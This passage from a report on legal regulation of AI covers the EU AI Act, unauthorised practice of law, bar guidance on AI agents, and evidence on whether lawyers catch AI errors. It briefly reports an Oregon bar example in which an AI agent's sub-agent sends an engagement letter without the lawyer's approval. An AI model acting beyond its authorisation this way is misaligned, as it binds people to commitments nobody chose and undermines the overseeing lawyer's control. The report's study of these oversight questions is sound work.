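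- carry out a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that matters to one of the listed uses

For example, an employer could use software to sort incoming job applications by date or file type, or to polish a rejection letter that a manager had written. Software that evaluated applicants' personal characteristics would be profiling them, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Conventional template software probably doesn't need the exemption, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only follow rules written by people.

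*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines do not treat a system as "preparatory" merely because a company puts a person at the end of the process. If that person cannot in fact overturn the system's output, the system stays in the high-risk class.

Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Bauer points out that these abilities are hard to verify from outside. A regulator can check that a company appointed and trained someone, but can't so easily check whether that person would notice a mistake. He cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

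These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but Bauer reports that an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Ordinary contract negotiation between companies usually falls outside both Article 22 and the high-risk rules. Article 22 covers decisions about individuals, and negotiating a supply contract is not on the Annex III list, so the question of whether the software's task was preparatory does not arise. The supplier's agent could agree to unlimited liability without triggering either set of rules. An agent that set the terms of individual employees' contracts could be covered, and so could one that helped an arbitrator apply the law to a dispute.

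### The supplier's contract under each rule

Suppose a vendor with no licensed lawyers runs the supplier's contract software as a paid service. The software generates the first draft, then accepts both the customer's 140% cap and clause 19, the uncapped promise to pay for data breaches. Nobody at the supplier reviews the reply. The table shows whether the vendor is likely to be practising law or, in Germany, providing a legal service.

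| Approach | Drafting the 100% cap | Accepting 140% | Accepting clause 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reynoso* | Probably not, if the vendor claims no legal expertise | Probably not | Probably, especially if it does claim expertise |
| *Janson* | Quite possibly | Quite possibly | Probably |
| *Lola* | No | No | Doubtful, if the software exercised no judgement |
| *Smartlaw* | No | Probably not | Probably |
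| England and Wales | No | No | No |

The supplier in the example is English, so the last row is the relevant one. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people, and negotiating a commercial contract is not one of them.

The approaches differ first on the template. Under Laughrey's reasoning, the vendor might be practising law as soon as its software assembled the draft, because someone had to build legal knowledge into the program. The German judges would treat the draft as a standard document, produced without assessing the supplier's case.

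The 140% cap is easier because it falls within the limit the supplier's lawyer set. *Janson* is again the least predictable, since Laughrey looked at the whole service rather than the difficulty of each step.

The software accepted clause 19 without detecting that it removed the cap, so it arguably exercised no legal judgement. On the reasoning in *Lola*, the worst mistake in the negotiation would then look the least like legal practice. The German statute avoids this result because it covers an activity that *requires* a legal assessment. Deciding whether to accept an unlimited promise requires one, even if the software never makes it.

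The answers would also change if the supplier's own lawyer used the software and approved the reply. The vendor would then be supplying a tool to a professional, and the lawyer's conduct rules would determine how much checking the lawyer had to do.

### Does legal practice shrink as machines improve?

At the hearing in *Lola*, Judge Raymond Lohier asked about work so basic that a computer could nearly replace the person doing it, "How in the world is that the practice of law?" (Above the Law, *Second Circuit Sympathetic To Contract Attorneys?*, 2015).

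If a task stops being legal practice once a machine can do it entirely, the profession loses control of more work as AI improves. In 2015 software could sort documents by search term, and it can now draft contracts, propose redlines and answer legal questions. If it eventually does all of a lawyer's work well, nothing would be left for a licence to cover. Kira Systems' *Implications of Lola v Skadden for document reviewers and their computer replacements* (2015) drew a related conclusion, that machines might not be capable of unauthorised practice. Kira sold contract-review software, so it would have benefited from such a rule.

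The facts of *Reynoso* are a good reason not to read the concession literally. In 2002, Ziinet chose a debtor's exemptions with no human help. If anything a machine can do is not legal practice, then choosing exemptions stopped being legal practice once Frankfort's software could do it. Fletcher held the opposite. Because the defendants were a company and its owner, the court could impose fines and a ban without deciding whether a machine can practise law.

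It makes more sense to read "a machine" as shorthand for work that needs no judgement, which was a natural way to speak in 2015. Pooler's main argument was about judgement, and the concession came at the end. On this reading, a model that can assess clause 19 properly is doing work that used to require a lawyer, and the assessment does not become clerical because a model can do it. A court would have to decide who may offer that service to the public.

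The literal reading makes the boundary of the profession depend on the latest test results. Someone who prefers it could point to the word "entirely", because even the best models still fail most of the tasks in Harvey's benchmark, so for now a person has to check their work. But if models improved, a vendor might need a licence in March and not in June without changing the service it sold.

The purpose of the rule matters too. Lola wanted overtime pay, and a narrow definition of legal practice protected a worker doing routine work. In a case like *Reynoso*, the same definition would give customers less protection from bad advice. Courts could define the term differently for each purpose, although Pooler made that harder by relying on unauthorised-practice cases to settle a wage dispute.

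*Lola* may matter more for the people who check AI's work than for the machines. A lawyer who reads each proposed redline and decides whether it suits the client is exercising legal judgement. But a lawyer whose job is to click "accept" on whatever the software proposes, under a protocol someone else wrote, is doing much the same work that Lola said he did, and might have a reasonable claim to overtime.

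## Which decisions must a lawyer or client make in person?

If the supplier's own lawyer uses the software, the lawyer already has any licence the work requires, but the conduct rules that come with it limit what the lawyer can leave to a machine. Those rules reserve very few decisions for a particular person. The client decides whether to settle a dispute, for example. A lawyer can delegate much of the rest, but has to supervise the work and supply the professional judgement it needs. American bar associations have spent three years working out how this applies to AI, and most of what they have published is not binding.

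### What the Model Rules reserve

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. They bind lawyers only where a state has adopted them, and states often change the wording.

Under Rule 1.2, the client sets the objectives, and the lawyer consults the client about how to pursue them. A few decisions always belong to the client, including whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead.

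The supplier has no dispute to settle, but the same division applies. Its lawyer can explain that clause 19 removes the cap and estimate what a data breach might cost. Whoever has authority at the supplier should make the business decision of whether to take that risk to win the customer. A lawyer who accepted clause 19 without asking, whether personally or through software, would be making the client's decision.

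The client can make such a decision in advance. Under the official comments on Rule 1.2, a client may authorise a specific step at the start, and the lawyer may rely on that authority unless circumstances change materially. The comments on Rule 1.4, which covers communication, apply the same idea to settlements. If a client has told the lawyer to accept any offer above $50,000, the lawyer can accept an offer of $60,000 without telling the client first.

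Rule 2.1 requires the lawyer to exercise independent professional judgement and give candid advice. It doesn't mention exercising that judgement in advance, and it doesn't require the lawyer to do every task personally. Under Rules 5.1 and 5.3, a supervising lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers and nonlawyer staff act in line with the lawyer's own duties, but need not reread every letter they send.

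### Opinion 512 and its source in Florida

The ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. It said that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not need to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set, read those contracts and found the summaries accurate. The committee added that a tool built for legal work, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has good experience of it.

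The committee was stricter about judgement. Lawyers may not leave AI tools alone to advise clients, "negotiate clients' claims" or do other work that needs a lawyer's personal judgement or participation. This limit applies however well a tool performs in tests.

The wording closely follows Ethics Opinion 24-1, issued six months earlier, in which the Florida Bar (2024) told lawyers not to hand generative AI any work that might count as practising law. The Bar gave "the negotiation of claims" as an example and applied the same limit to every task that needs the lawyer's "personal judgment and participation". It drew on older opinions about what lawyers may delegate to paralegals and other assistants, and warned that lawyers who rely on AI run many of the same risks as those who rely on "inexperienced or overconfident nonlawyer assistants".

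The limit therefore began as a rule about people, which probably explains the odd reference to claims, since a paralegal at an injury firm might well be tempted to bargain with an insurance company. It also means nobody wrote the rule with a company's routine contracts in mind.

A lawyer who approves each reply before it goes out has not left the negotiation to the tool "alone," the word the ABA committee uses. Under Florida's wording, though, the same lawyer might have to argue that the software only drafted the replies and the lawyer still did the negotiating. A lawyer who watches an agent negotiate and steps in occasionally would have trouble under Florida's wording and be in an uncertain position under the ABA's.

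### Opinions about agents

Both opinions came out before AI agents were common in law firms. The Florida Bar is now considering a second opinion, on agents. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports that under the draft, agents should never negotiate claims, take depositions (the sworn questioning of witnesses before trial) or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. The draft also recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program.

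The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tells lawyers not to let an AI agent make "substantive legal determinations", give legal advice or act as a client's representative without "meaningful lawyer supervision" and review. The more freedom an agent has, the more oversight the lawyer must provide. In August 2025 the state's supreme court asked the State Bar to consider agents, and Mohebbi and Brewer (2026), in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, describe the section on them as the most substantive addition to the guidance.

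The most important passage for a negotiating agent is in the section on confidentiality. Lawyers must not let an agent send client information outside the firm on its own, including in automated communications, "without appropriate safeguards and human review". An agent's reply to the customer would reveal that the supplier accepts a cap of 140%, which is client information. A cautious Californian lawyer would therefore read the reply before the agent sends it, even though the playbook allows the figure.

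The State Bar's guidance on oversight is not entirely consistent. It describes a sliding scale, but it also makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". If lawyers must approve each one before it takes effect, the software has little autonomy for the scale to apply to. The State Bar may have meant that lawyers could supervise low-risk steps more lightly, but the guidance doesn't identify any such steps.

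The State Bar of California has been rewriting its proposed comments about AI on the conduct rules. The first version of a comment on competence would have required a lawyer to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" regarding any output used for a client (quoted in Dent, 2026, *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*). After public consultation, the State Bar's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced this with a duty to exercise professional judgement about all aspects of using the technology, including "the inputs and outputs". The second version kept an express duty to verify only for legal authorities that a lawyer cites.

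The first version would have required a review of every redline. The change would help a lawyer who wants to use an agent within limits. A playbook is an input, so a lawyer who wrote one carefully could claim to have exercised judgement about part of the agent's work.

The Oregon State Bar's opinion *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) answers "Yes, qualified" to whether lawyers may use chatbots to communicate with clients and potential clients. In its main example of what could go wrong, a lawyer tells an AI agent to "engage a person to become a client". The agent divides the job among several smaller agents, and one of them sends an engagement letter, the contract between a lawyer and a client, without asking the lawyer. In Oregon, a person who reasonably believes that a lawyer represents them may be that lawyer's client, so the lawyer could owe duties to someone they have never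 heard of.

Although this example is about marketing, the agent has offered someone a contract that no person chose to offer. The Oregon State Bar advises that it would be "prudent" to require a lawyer to approve an agent's autonomous actions. It also suggests automatically notifying a lawyer whenever a potential client talks to the chatbot, so that the lawyer or trained staff can promptly check whether the conversation has created a lawyer-client relationship.

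Two other states have addressed agents more generally. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) takes the view that neither agents nor generative AI creates new ethical duties for lawyers. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) devotes a separate guideline to agents and "systems authorized to act". Katz (2026), in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*, reports that the association told lawyers the guidelines should help ensure that legal decisions are "in human hands".

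### Which of these bind a lawyer?

The conduct rules bind lawyers once a state adopts them, and a lawyer who breaks them can lose their licence. The opinions and guidance explain how bar officials understand the rules. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* notes that Opinion 512 does not bind lawyers. In Florida, a grievance committee cannot base action on an advisory opinion, according to RumbergerKirk's *The Florida Bar Provides Guidance on Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The table shows the status of the 2026 documents as of early December.

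| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| Florida's proposed opinion on agents | Committee vote due in December, final vote likely in spring 2027; advisory even if approved |
| California's guidance | In force since May as guidance on existing duties |
| California's proposed comments | Open for public comment again until 12 January 2027 |
| Oregon's opinion | Approved in February; advisory |
| Alabama's opinion | Interprets existing rules |
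| New York's guidelines | Approved on 31 October; guidance only |

The California deadline comes from the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page. Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) confirms that the New York guidelines don't amend the state's conduct rules.

Advisory opinions still matter in practice. Oregon's rules let a disciplinary panel consider a lawyer's good-faith effort to follow one. A lawyer anywhere who ignored a clear opinion would find it harder to argue that they had made reasonable efforts to supervise.

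Commentators disagree about how much California's comments would change. Daily Journal's *California State Bar’s proposed AI ethics rules put attorneys on notice* argues that they create new grounds for sanctions, whereas Indisputably's *California’s Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations* says they only elaborate on existing duties. Indisputably is formally right, because California treats comments as guidance on the rules and not as part of them. But the risk to a careless lawyer would probably rise in practice, because a prosecutor could cite a sentence about AI instead of having to argue from the word "competence".

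The clearest new binding rules concern court filings. In June 2026 Florida's supreme court adopted rules that will require lawyers, and people representing themselves, to certify that whatever they cite exists and is accurate (LaGrone, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*). A court can easily check whether a case exists, but a rule requiring lawyers to certify that a concession was wise would be much harder to write.

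State legislatures may add their own rules. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*, reports that California is one of the first states to address this use explicitly in a bill. Dent describes the June version of a California bill, SB 574, which required reasonable steps to verify AI material and kept confidential information out of public AI systems. According to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*, a committee of the New York City Bar Association would prefer a national framework in the Model Rules. That would help firms that work in several states, but each state would still have to adopt it.

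### England: Garfield AI and Mazur

English law reserves the conduct of litigation for authorised people, so an AI service that takes people's cases through the courts needs a regulator's permission.

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield AI, the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, from the first reminder letter to the documents for a trial. The SRA's conditions include that the client must approve each step before the software takes it, that the software can't propose case law, and that named solicitors are accountable for what it produces.

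This gives the client a bigger role than the American opinions do. A builder who approves a letter demanding £3,000 can confirm that the customer owes the money and decide whether suing is worth the trouble. But the builder probably can't tell whether the letter makes the right legal argument, so the firm still needs to do its own checks. Philip Young, one of Garfield's founders, planned to check every output at first and later only samples.

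*Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* concerned how much litigation a solicitor can leave to someone else. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys was suing two former clients over unpaid fees, and it used another firm, which let an employee who was not an authorised solicitor run the case. In September 2025 the High Court held that such an employee could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it, even under supervision. The ruling alarmed many firms because they relied on experienced staff without that authorisation to run routine cases.

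The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in 2026. It held that an unauthorised employee may carry out the work on behalf of an authorised person, provided the authorised person keeps responsibility for it and properly supervises the employee.

The dispute was about a person, so it doesn't settle what software may do. But the appeal judgment makes an arrangement like Garfield's easier to defend, because it allows an authorised solicitor to be responsible for litigation without personally taking each step. The judgment would be little help to a solicitor who gave a software agent a set of cases and never looked at them again.

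### Does a ban on negotiating claims cover ordinary contracts?

A claim is normally a demand that one side makes against another, such as an injured person's demand for compensation. The refunds and hospital bills in Liu's experiments fit that description. Neither the supplier nor its customer is making a claim against the other, so on a natural reading the ban does not cover their negotiation.

However, in both opinions claims are only an example of work that needs a lawyer's personal judgement, and some contract terms plainly belong in that category. Accepting 140% under a playbook that allows 150% takes only arithmetic, but accepting clause 19 involves understanding how two clauses interact and then deciding whether to take a risk that nobody at the supplier has considered. A lawyer who let an agent accept it alone would probably go beyond what Opinion 512 allows, even though neither side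 had a claim.

If that is right, the limit depends on the individual term, not the type of contract. This is sensible but awkward for an agent, which would have to recognise that clause 19 needs a lawyer's judgement before sending the clause to one. If the agent misfiled the clause under data protection, it would also miss the need for a lawyer, unless the supplier had told it to escalate every clause that no rule clearly covers.

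Sending the reply could also breach Model Rule 4.2, which bars a lawyer who is representing a client from discussing the matter with someone the lawyer knows has their own lawyer, unless that lawyer agrees or the law allows it. Suppose the supplier's lawyer runs an agent that answers whoever sent the last draft. If the customer's lawyer has been handling the contract but the customer's sales manager forwards a draft, the agent might start negotiating directly with the manager. The supplier's own sales manager could send the same message, because the companies themselves are free to talk to each other.

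### Can a lawyer exercise judgement in advance?

Nobody seriously objects when a lawyer writes a standard contract once and colleagues use it 500 times. Approving a playbook for an agent is similar in that the lawyer decides how to handle a type of case and someone or something else applies that decision. But a playbook must also cover changes the other side writes.

Under the comments on Rule 1.2, a client's advance permission holds until circumstances change materially. The comments concern the client's authority, not the lawyer's judgement, but the same test could be applied to a playbook. If a lawyer has approved caps of up to 150%, that approval would count as a real decision about a 140% cap in an otherwise ordinary contract. Once the customer adds an uncapped promise, the lawyer's earlier reasoning no longer fits, and someone needs to reconsider the cap.

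How well the lawyer knows the client matters too. An in-house lawyer who sets a limit for one company can consider its insurance, its cash and its appetite for risk. A law firm that sold the same playbook to 50 companies would know much less about each, so it could hardly claim to have judged what any one of them needed.

A playbook can also become outdated. A limit that a lawyer set when the supplier had ten small customers may be reckless once the supplier stores data for a hospital. California's guidance requires lawyers to reassess their AI systems periodically because the software changes, and the same reasoning applies to playbooks because the client's business changes.

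None of the state documents clearly establishes that a playbook is enough. The best support is California's draft wording about inputs, but that wording is not yet in force and also requires judgement about outputs. A lawyer who relies on a playbook today has a respectable argument, but a disciplinary panel might not accept it.

### A purchasing team without a lawyer

These rules govern lawyers. If Walmart's buyers use Pactum's agents to agree prices with suppliers and no lawyer takes part, no bar association can discipline anyone over the result. Contract law and the company's own limits on who may approve what still apply.

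A lawyer who helps the team has duties in giving that help. If the supplier's in-house lawyer wrote a playbook for the purchasing department, the lawyer had to do it competently and advise honestly on its limits. The lawyer would not normally have to supervise every later deal, because Rule 5.3 applies to nonlawyers employed by, retained by or associated with a lawyer, and a buyer who reports to the head of purchasing usually is none of these.

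Who runs the agent can therefore matter more than what it does. If the legal department ran it, the lawyers would have to supervise it closely. If the sales department ran the same agent on the same contract, it would have no duties under the conduct rules. A sales director tired of waiting for legal approval might then use the agent without involving the lawyers.

The difference makes some sense, because conduct rules exist mainly to protect clients, who often cannot judge their lawyer's work. A company that negotiates for itself uses no lawyer, so it does not need that protection, and it has always been free to sign bad contracts without advice. But an agent can sign them much faster than a sales director can, and the company may wrongly assume that software sold for legal work comes with a lawyer's judgement.

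### The case for limited delegation

Many people who would benefit from a lawyer can't sensibly pay for one. At £200 an hour, a solicitor who spent ten hours recovering a £2,000 debt would cost as much as the debt itself. If a solicitor had to read every letter, Garfield would cost more, and some of its customers would go back to writing off what they were owed. Requiring a lawyer to review low-value contracts would also raise the cost, and some companies would keep signing them unread.

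Lawyers already delegate decisions within limits. A salesperson with authority to agree a cap of up to 150% can accept 140% without calling the legal department, and few people would think the company's lawyer negligent for allowing it. It would be strange to require a lawyer's approval when software makes the same comparison, which it does better than most salespeople.

A lawyer who must approve every reply may not exercise much judgement over each one. With as many replies to approve as the lender's reviewer in Darapaneni and colleagues' example, the lawyer might start approving them without reading them carefully. Requiring a signature on each reply would not by itself prevent this, and experiments on reviewers would be needed to find out how often it happens.

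### The case against, and the trouble with samples

The main argument against delegation is that someone must set the agent's limits before seeing the contract, while the other side writes its changes afterwards. A customer's lawyer who knows that an agent accepts anything up to 150% has a reason to leave the cap alone and put the real demand in a new clause. A human assistant might find that clause strange and ask about it, even without knowing why it mattered. The Florida Bar's comparison with an overconfident assistant fits here, because an agent can accept the clause with a fluent explanation and no sign of doubt.

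Critics also think Opinion 512 lets lawyers reduce checking too easily. National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) objects to the passage that allows less verification for familiar legal tools. The ABA's committee itself called generative AI "a rapidly moving target", so a lawyer's good experience with a tool last month may not predict how it performs after the vendor updates the model. The committee also cited a Stanford study in which legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Mississippi's bar nevertheless copied the passage into its Opinion 267 and advised lawyers to "trust but verify".

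The criticism is strongest for legal research, where a lawyer can check a citation in a minute and a false one can lead to sanctions. It is weaker for brainstorming, one of the ABA committee's examples, because a bad idea does no harm if the lawyer rejects it. National Law Review also recommends that lawyers verify output according to risk, which is similar to letting the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task.

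Its objection to the contract example is harder to answer. The ABA's committee did not specify how large the test set should be, how closely it should resemble the other contracts, or what should happen if a missed clause would be very expensive. These omissions matter because a small sample can easily miss a rare error. Suppose a tool gets one summary in fifty wrong, and a lawyer with 1,000 contracts tests it on 30 of them, chosen at random. The chance of finding no errors in the sample is

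> 0.98^30 ≈ 0.55

or 55%. The lawyer would then more likely than not conclude that the tool was accurate, and would rely on about 19 wrong summaries among the other 970 contracts.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the summaries are for. Nineteen errors hardly matter if the lawyer wants to know roughly how many contracts renew automatically, but if the lawyer is looking for uncapped promises before the sale of the supplier, one of those errors could cost more than all the other contracts are worth. A larger sample would help only slowly, because the lawyer would have to read about 150 contracts to have a 95% chance of finding even one error. For a clause that dangerous, searching all 1,000 contracts by a second method would be more useful than reading more summaries of ordinary contracts.

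## Do reviewing lawyers catch the software's errors?

Courts and bar associations mostly deal with AI's mistakes by telling lawyers to review its work. Whether that helps depends partly on the kind of mistake. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) separates errors of commission from errors of omission. An error of commission, such as a fabricated citation, appears in the output, where a lawyer can check it against the record. Nothing in the output points to an error of omission, such as failing to find a binding court decision, so Williams argues that a reviewer can find it only by redoing the software's work.

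Suppose the supplier's software sends a lawyer a short report on the customer's changes. If the report gives the new cap as 104% instead of 140%, the lawyer can find the mistake by looking at clause 12. But if it leaves out clause 19, the uncapped data-breach promise from the earlier example, checking every line of the report won't reveal the omission.

The report might also list clause 19 as "Data protection: no issues". This is an error of commission, since the false statement appears in the report. But it looks just like the correct entries around it, so the lawyer would have to open the clause to discover the error.

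Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot meet a lawyer's duty to find omissions, "even in principle". This is true of a lawyer who sees only the report, but a little too strong for contracts, where the supplier's lawyer also has the draft. A lawyer who knows that customers usually want something about data breaches might find it odd that this one apparently didn't, and check the draft. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) say that to recover from an AI tool's mistakes, users must notice that the tool has made an important choice and know enough to judge it. The supplier's lawyer knows enough to judge clause 19, but may never notice that the software skipped it.

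### The error rates that New York's guidance asks for

Williams studied the rules, reports and training materials on AI from New York's courts and bar associations. Since June 2026, judges there have been able to adopt a model rule that requires anyone who uses AI for a court filing to understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations" and carefully review the result. The rule doesn't mention error rates, but training materials tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate", and a bar association report advises legal aid organisations to track their own error rates.

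For most tools, nobody has measured such a rate. The benchmarks described earlier help a little, but each tests particular products on particular tasks at one moment, so a lawyer with a different tool or a different kind of contract can't assume the result applies. They also mostly leave out the reviewer. According to Williams, a lawyer needs to know how often a tool fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure before it does harm. Research on legal AI has partly established how often tools fail, but has hardly studied how likely reviewers are to catch the failures in time.

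Williams finds that, without evidence, courts and bar associations rely on procedure. Lawyers attend training, firms write policies, and someone signs to confirm that a review took place. The signature makes that person responsible for the filing, but it doesn't show how good the review was. New York's court system also approves AI tools for its own staff. Approval means that a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular task.

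Lawyers do have good evidence about one older kind of software, technology-assisted review. In litigation, each side may have to search a huge number of emails and files for relevant ones, and this software sorts them. Because the collection is fixed, lawyers can read a sample, estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found, and show the court the figure. Courts have accepted this for over a decade.

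Williams doubts that these methods will work for generated text, since every document is different and some take as much work to check as to write. But some contract work resembles the older task. A company that searches 1,000 signed contracts for uncapped promises has a fixed collection and a yes-or-no question. It could measure how many of those promises the software misses, although it would have to read many contracts if they were rare.

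### How many errors survive review?

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of the software's errors that the reviewer finds. A company that knew this rate could estimate how many errors remain after review:

> surviving errors = number of documents × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

In a hypothetical example, software reviews 1,000 contracts and makes one mistake in 5% of them. Lawyers catch 60% of the 50 mistakes and miss 20. The company then buys a better tool, which makes one mistake in only 1% of the same number of contracts. Because the lawyers now rarely find anything wrong, they read less carefully, catching only 30% of the ten mistakes and missing seven.

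The company is better off, even though its lawyers are half as good at finding mistakes as they were. Any tool with an error rate below 2% would beat the original arrangement even if nobody reviewed its work. But a smaller improvement could leave the company worse off. With an error rate of 3% and a catch rate of 30%, the lawyers would miss 21 mistakes, one more than before.

The formula treats every mistake alike, but reviewers find some kinds much more easily than others. Suppose 40 of the original 50 mistakes are visible in the output and ten are omissions. Lawyers who catch 30 of the visible ones and none of the omissions still have a catch rate of 60%. But half of the 20 surviving mistakes are omissions, and one of those might leave a promise uncapped. The formula also leaves out mistakes that reviewers add, for example by changing a correct clause to a wrong one.

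A company sees only the mistakes that its lawyers catch. With the better tool, they would correct three contracts in 1,000. They would also correct three if the tool still made mistakes in 5% of contracts, or 50 in 1,000, and they caught only 6% of those, leaving 47 uncorrected. A manager who looked only at the number of corrections could not tell these two situations apart. Williams makes a similar point about acceptance rates, which can be high because the tool is reliable or because the reviewer is lenient.

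### Evidence from other fields

Research outside law suggests that lawyers may catch a smaller share of errors as software takes on more of the work. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it tended to cope worse, especially if it had been selecting actions rather than only analysing information.

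In legal software, this is the move from a reviewing tool to a recommending system. If a tool only marked clause 19 as new, the supplier's lawyer would have to think of a reply, which would be difficult without reading the clause. The lawyer could skip that reading if a system proposed accepting the clause, and simply agree. The experiments did not test lawyers, so applying their results here is a plausible guess.

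People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

Reading a contract is very different from glancing at a picture, so these percentages don't carry over to contract review. But the result suggests that a test can overstate how many mistakes lawyers catch in ordinary work. If a law firm plants a mistake in every second contract, its lawyers will probably catch a larger share than in a normal month, when they might see one mistake in a hundred contracts.

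The trial of 40 clinicians mentioned earlier can't provide a catch rate either, because Bauer's figure of 45.5% is a share of the errors the clinicians made, not of the wrong advice they received.

### Law students and default judgments

A 2026 controlled trial tested people on real legal documents. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can give the claimant a default judgment. Staff at the main court in Los Angeles receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year and have about four minutes to check each one. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues worked with the court to build an AI assistant for this job (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026).

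In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment that the court handled without the software, six had defects so serious that the court should have refused them, such as a debt that was too old to sue over. The court refused none of the six. Claimants made these errors, not software, but the court's failure to catch them is an example of a busy reviewer missing rare and serious problems.

In the trial, 66 law students spent 80 minutes learning the task and then reviewed cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Worledge and colleagues gave the assistant to a randomly chosen group of the students. For each of the court's requirements, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted the relevant passages from the case file, which students could open. It ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model.

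Across 204 reviews in each group, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. The table shows how many defects in the claimants' papers each group found:

| Requirement | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim brought in time | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Debtor's address | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
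| Request matches the original complaint | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Altogether, the students found 67 of 89 defects without the assistant and 75 with it. Most of the difference comes from the third row, and Worledge and colleagues warn that this difference reflects only one or two cases, presumably because several students reviewed the same ones. The benefit is clearer for false alarms. When students rejected a request over the date of last payment, they were right 41% of the time without the assistant and 57% with it.

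The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that the other group judged correctly. When judging whether the request matched the complaint, the assistant alone was right 93% of the time and the students using it were right 91% of the time. On the other six requirements, the students using it did slightly better than the assistant alone.

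Court staff might do worse than the students, because they have less than half the time and may rely on the assistant more. But they also know the work much better, which could help them catch its mistakes. The trial may also have disadvantaged the unaided students, because after ten minutes the researchers' website marked any requirement a student had not reached as satisfied.

The assistant also had an easier task than the supplier's software. It answered each requirement on a fixed list, so a student could see that it had skipped none. The supplier's playbook has no entry for an uncapped promise, so a report that followed the playbook would have no line about one for the lawyer to check.

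### Other studies of lawyers and law students

Worledge and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on legal work. In one, 206 law students read the complaints that start lawsuits. When AI highlighted important passages, they finished 30% faster with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. This slightly favours tools that keep the original text in view, where a reader can still notice something the software ignored. In another experiment, 59 law students completed drafting assignments much faster with GPT-4, and the quality of their work changed little.

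Fewer studies have tested practising lawyers. A 2025 test with four software lawyers found substantial time savings but did not quantify any change in accuracy. None of these experiments gave lawyers redlines with known mistakes and counted how many they caught, so the supplier has no measured catch rate for the formula.

Surveys can show whether people say they check. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, asked 380 Indian law students how often they verified AI's citations. Students who had repeatedly come across fabricated citations rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. John and colleagues think students start to check after a bad experience. The cause could also run the other way, since a student who never looks up a citation is unlikely to discover that it is fake.

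A chatbot's confidence is a poor guide to what needs checking. John and colleagues gave three consumer chatbots 60 contract law problems and asked for a verdict and a confidence score out of ten. ChatGPT was wrong but rated its confidence at nine or higher on 6.7% of the problems, Perplexity on 15.0% and Meta AI on 31.7%. A reviewer who skipped the confident answers would have missed these mistakes. The prompt told the chatbots to act as senior judges and give a definite verdict, which may have made them sound more certain.

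### Fake citations in court

Court filings show what happens outside experiments. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations, mostly fake citations. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, with 117 by then in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem.

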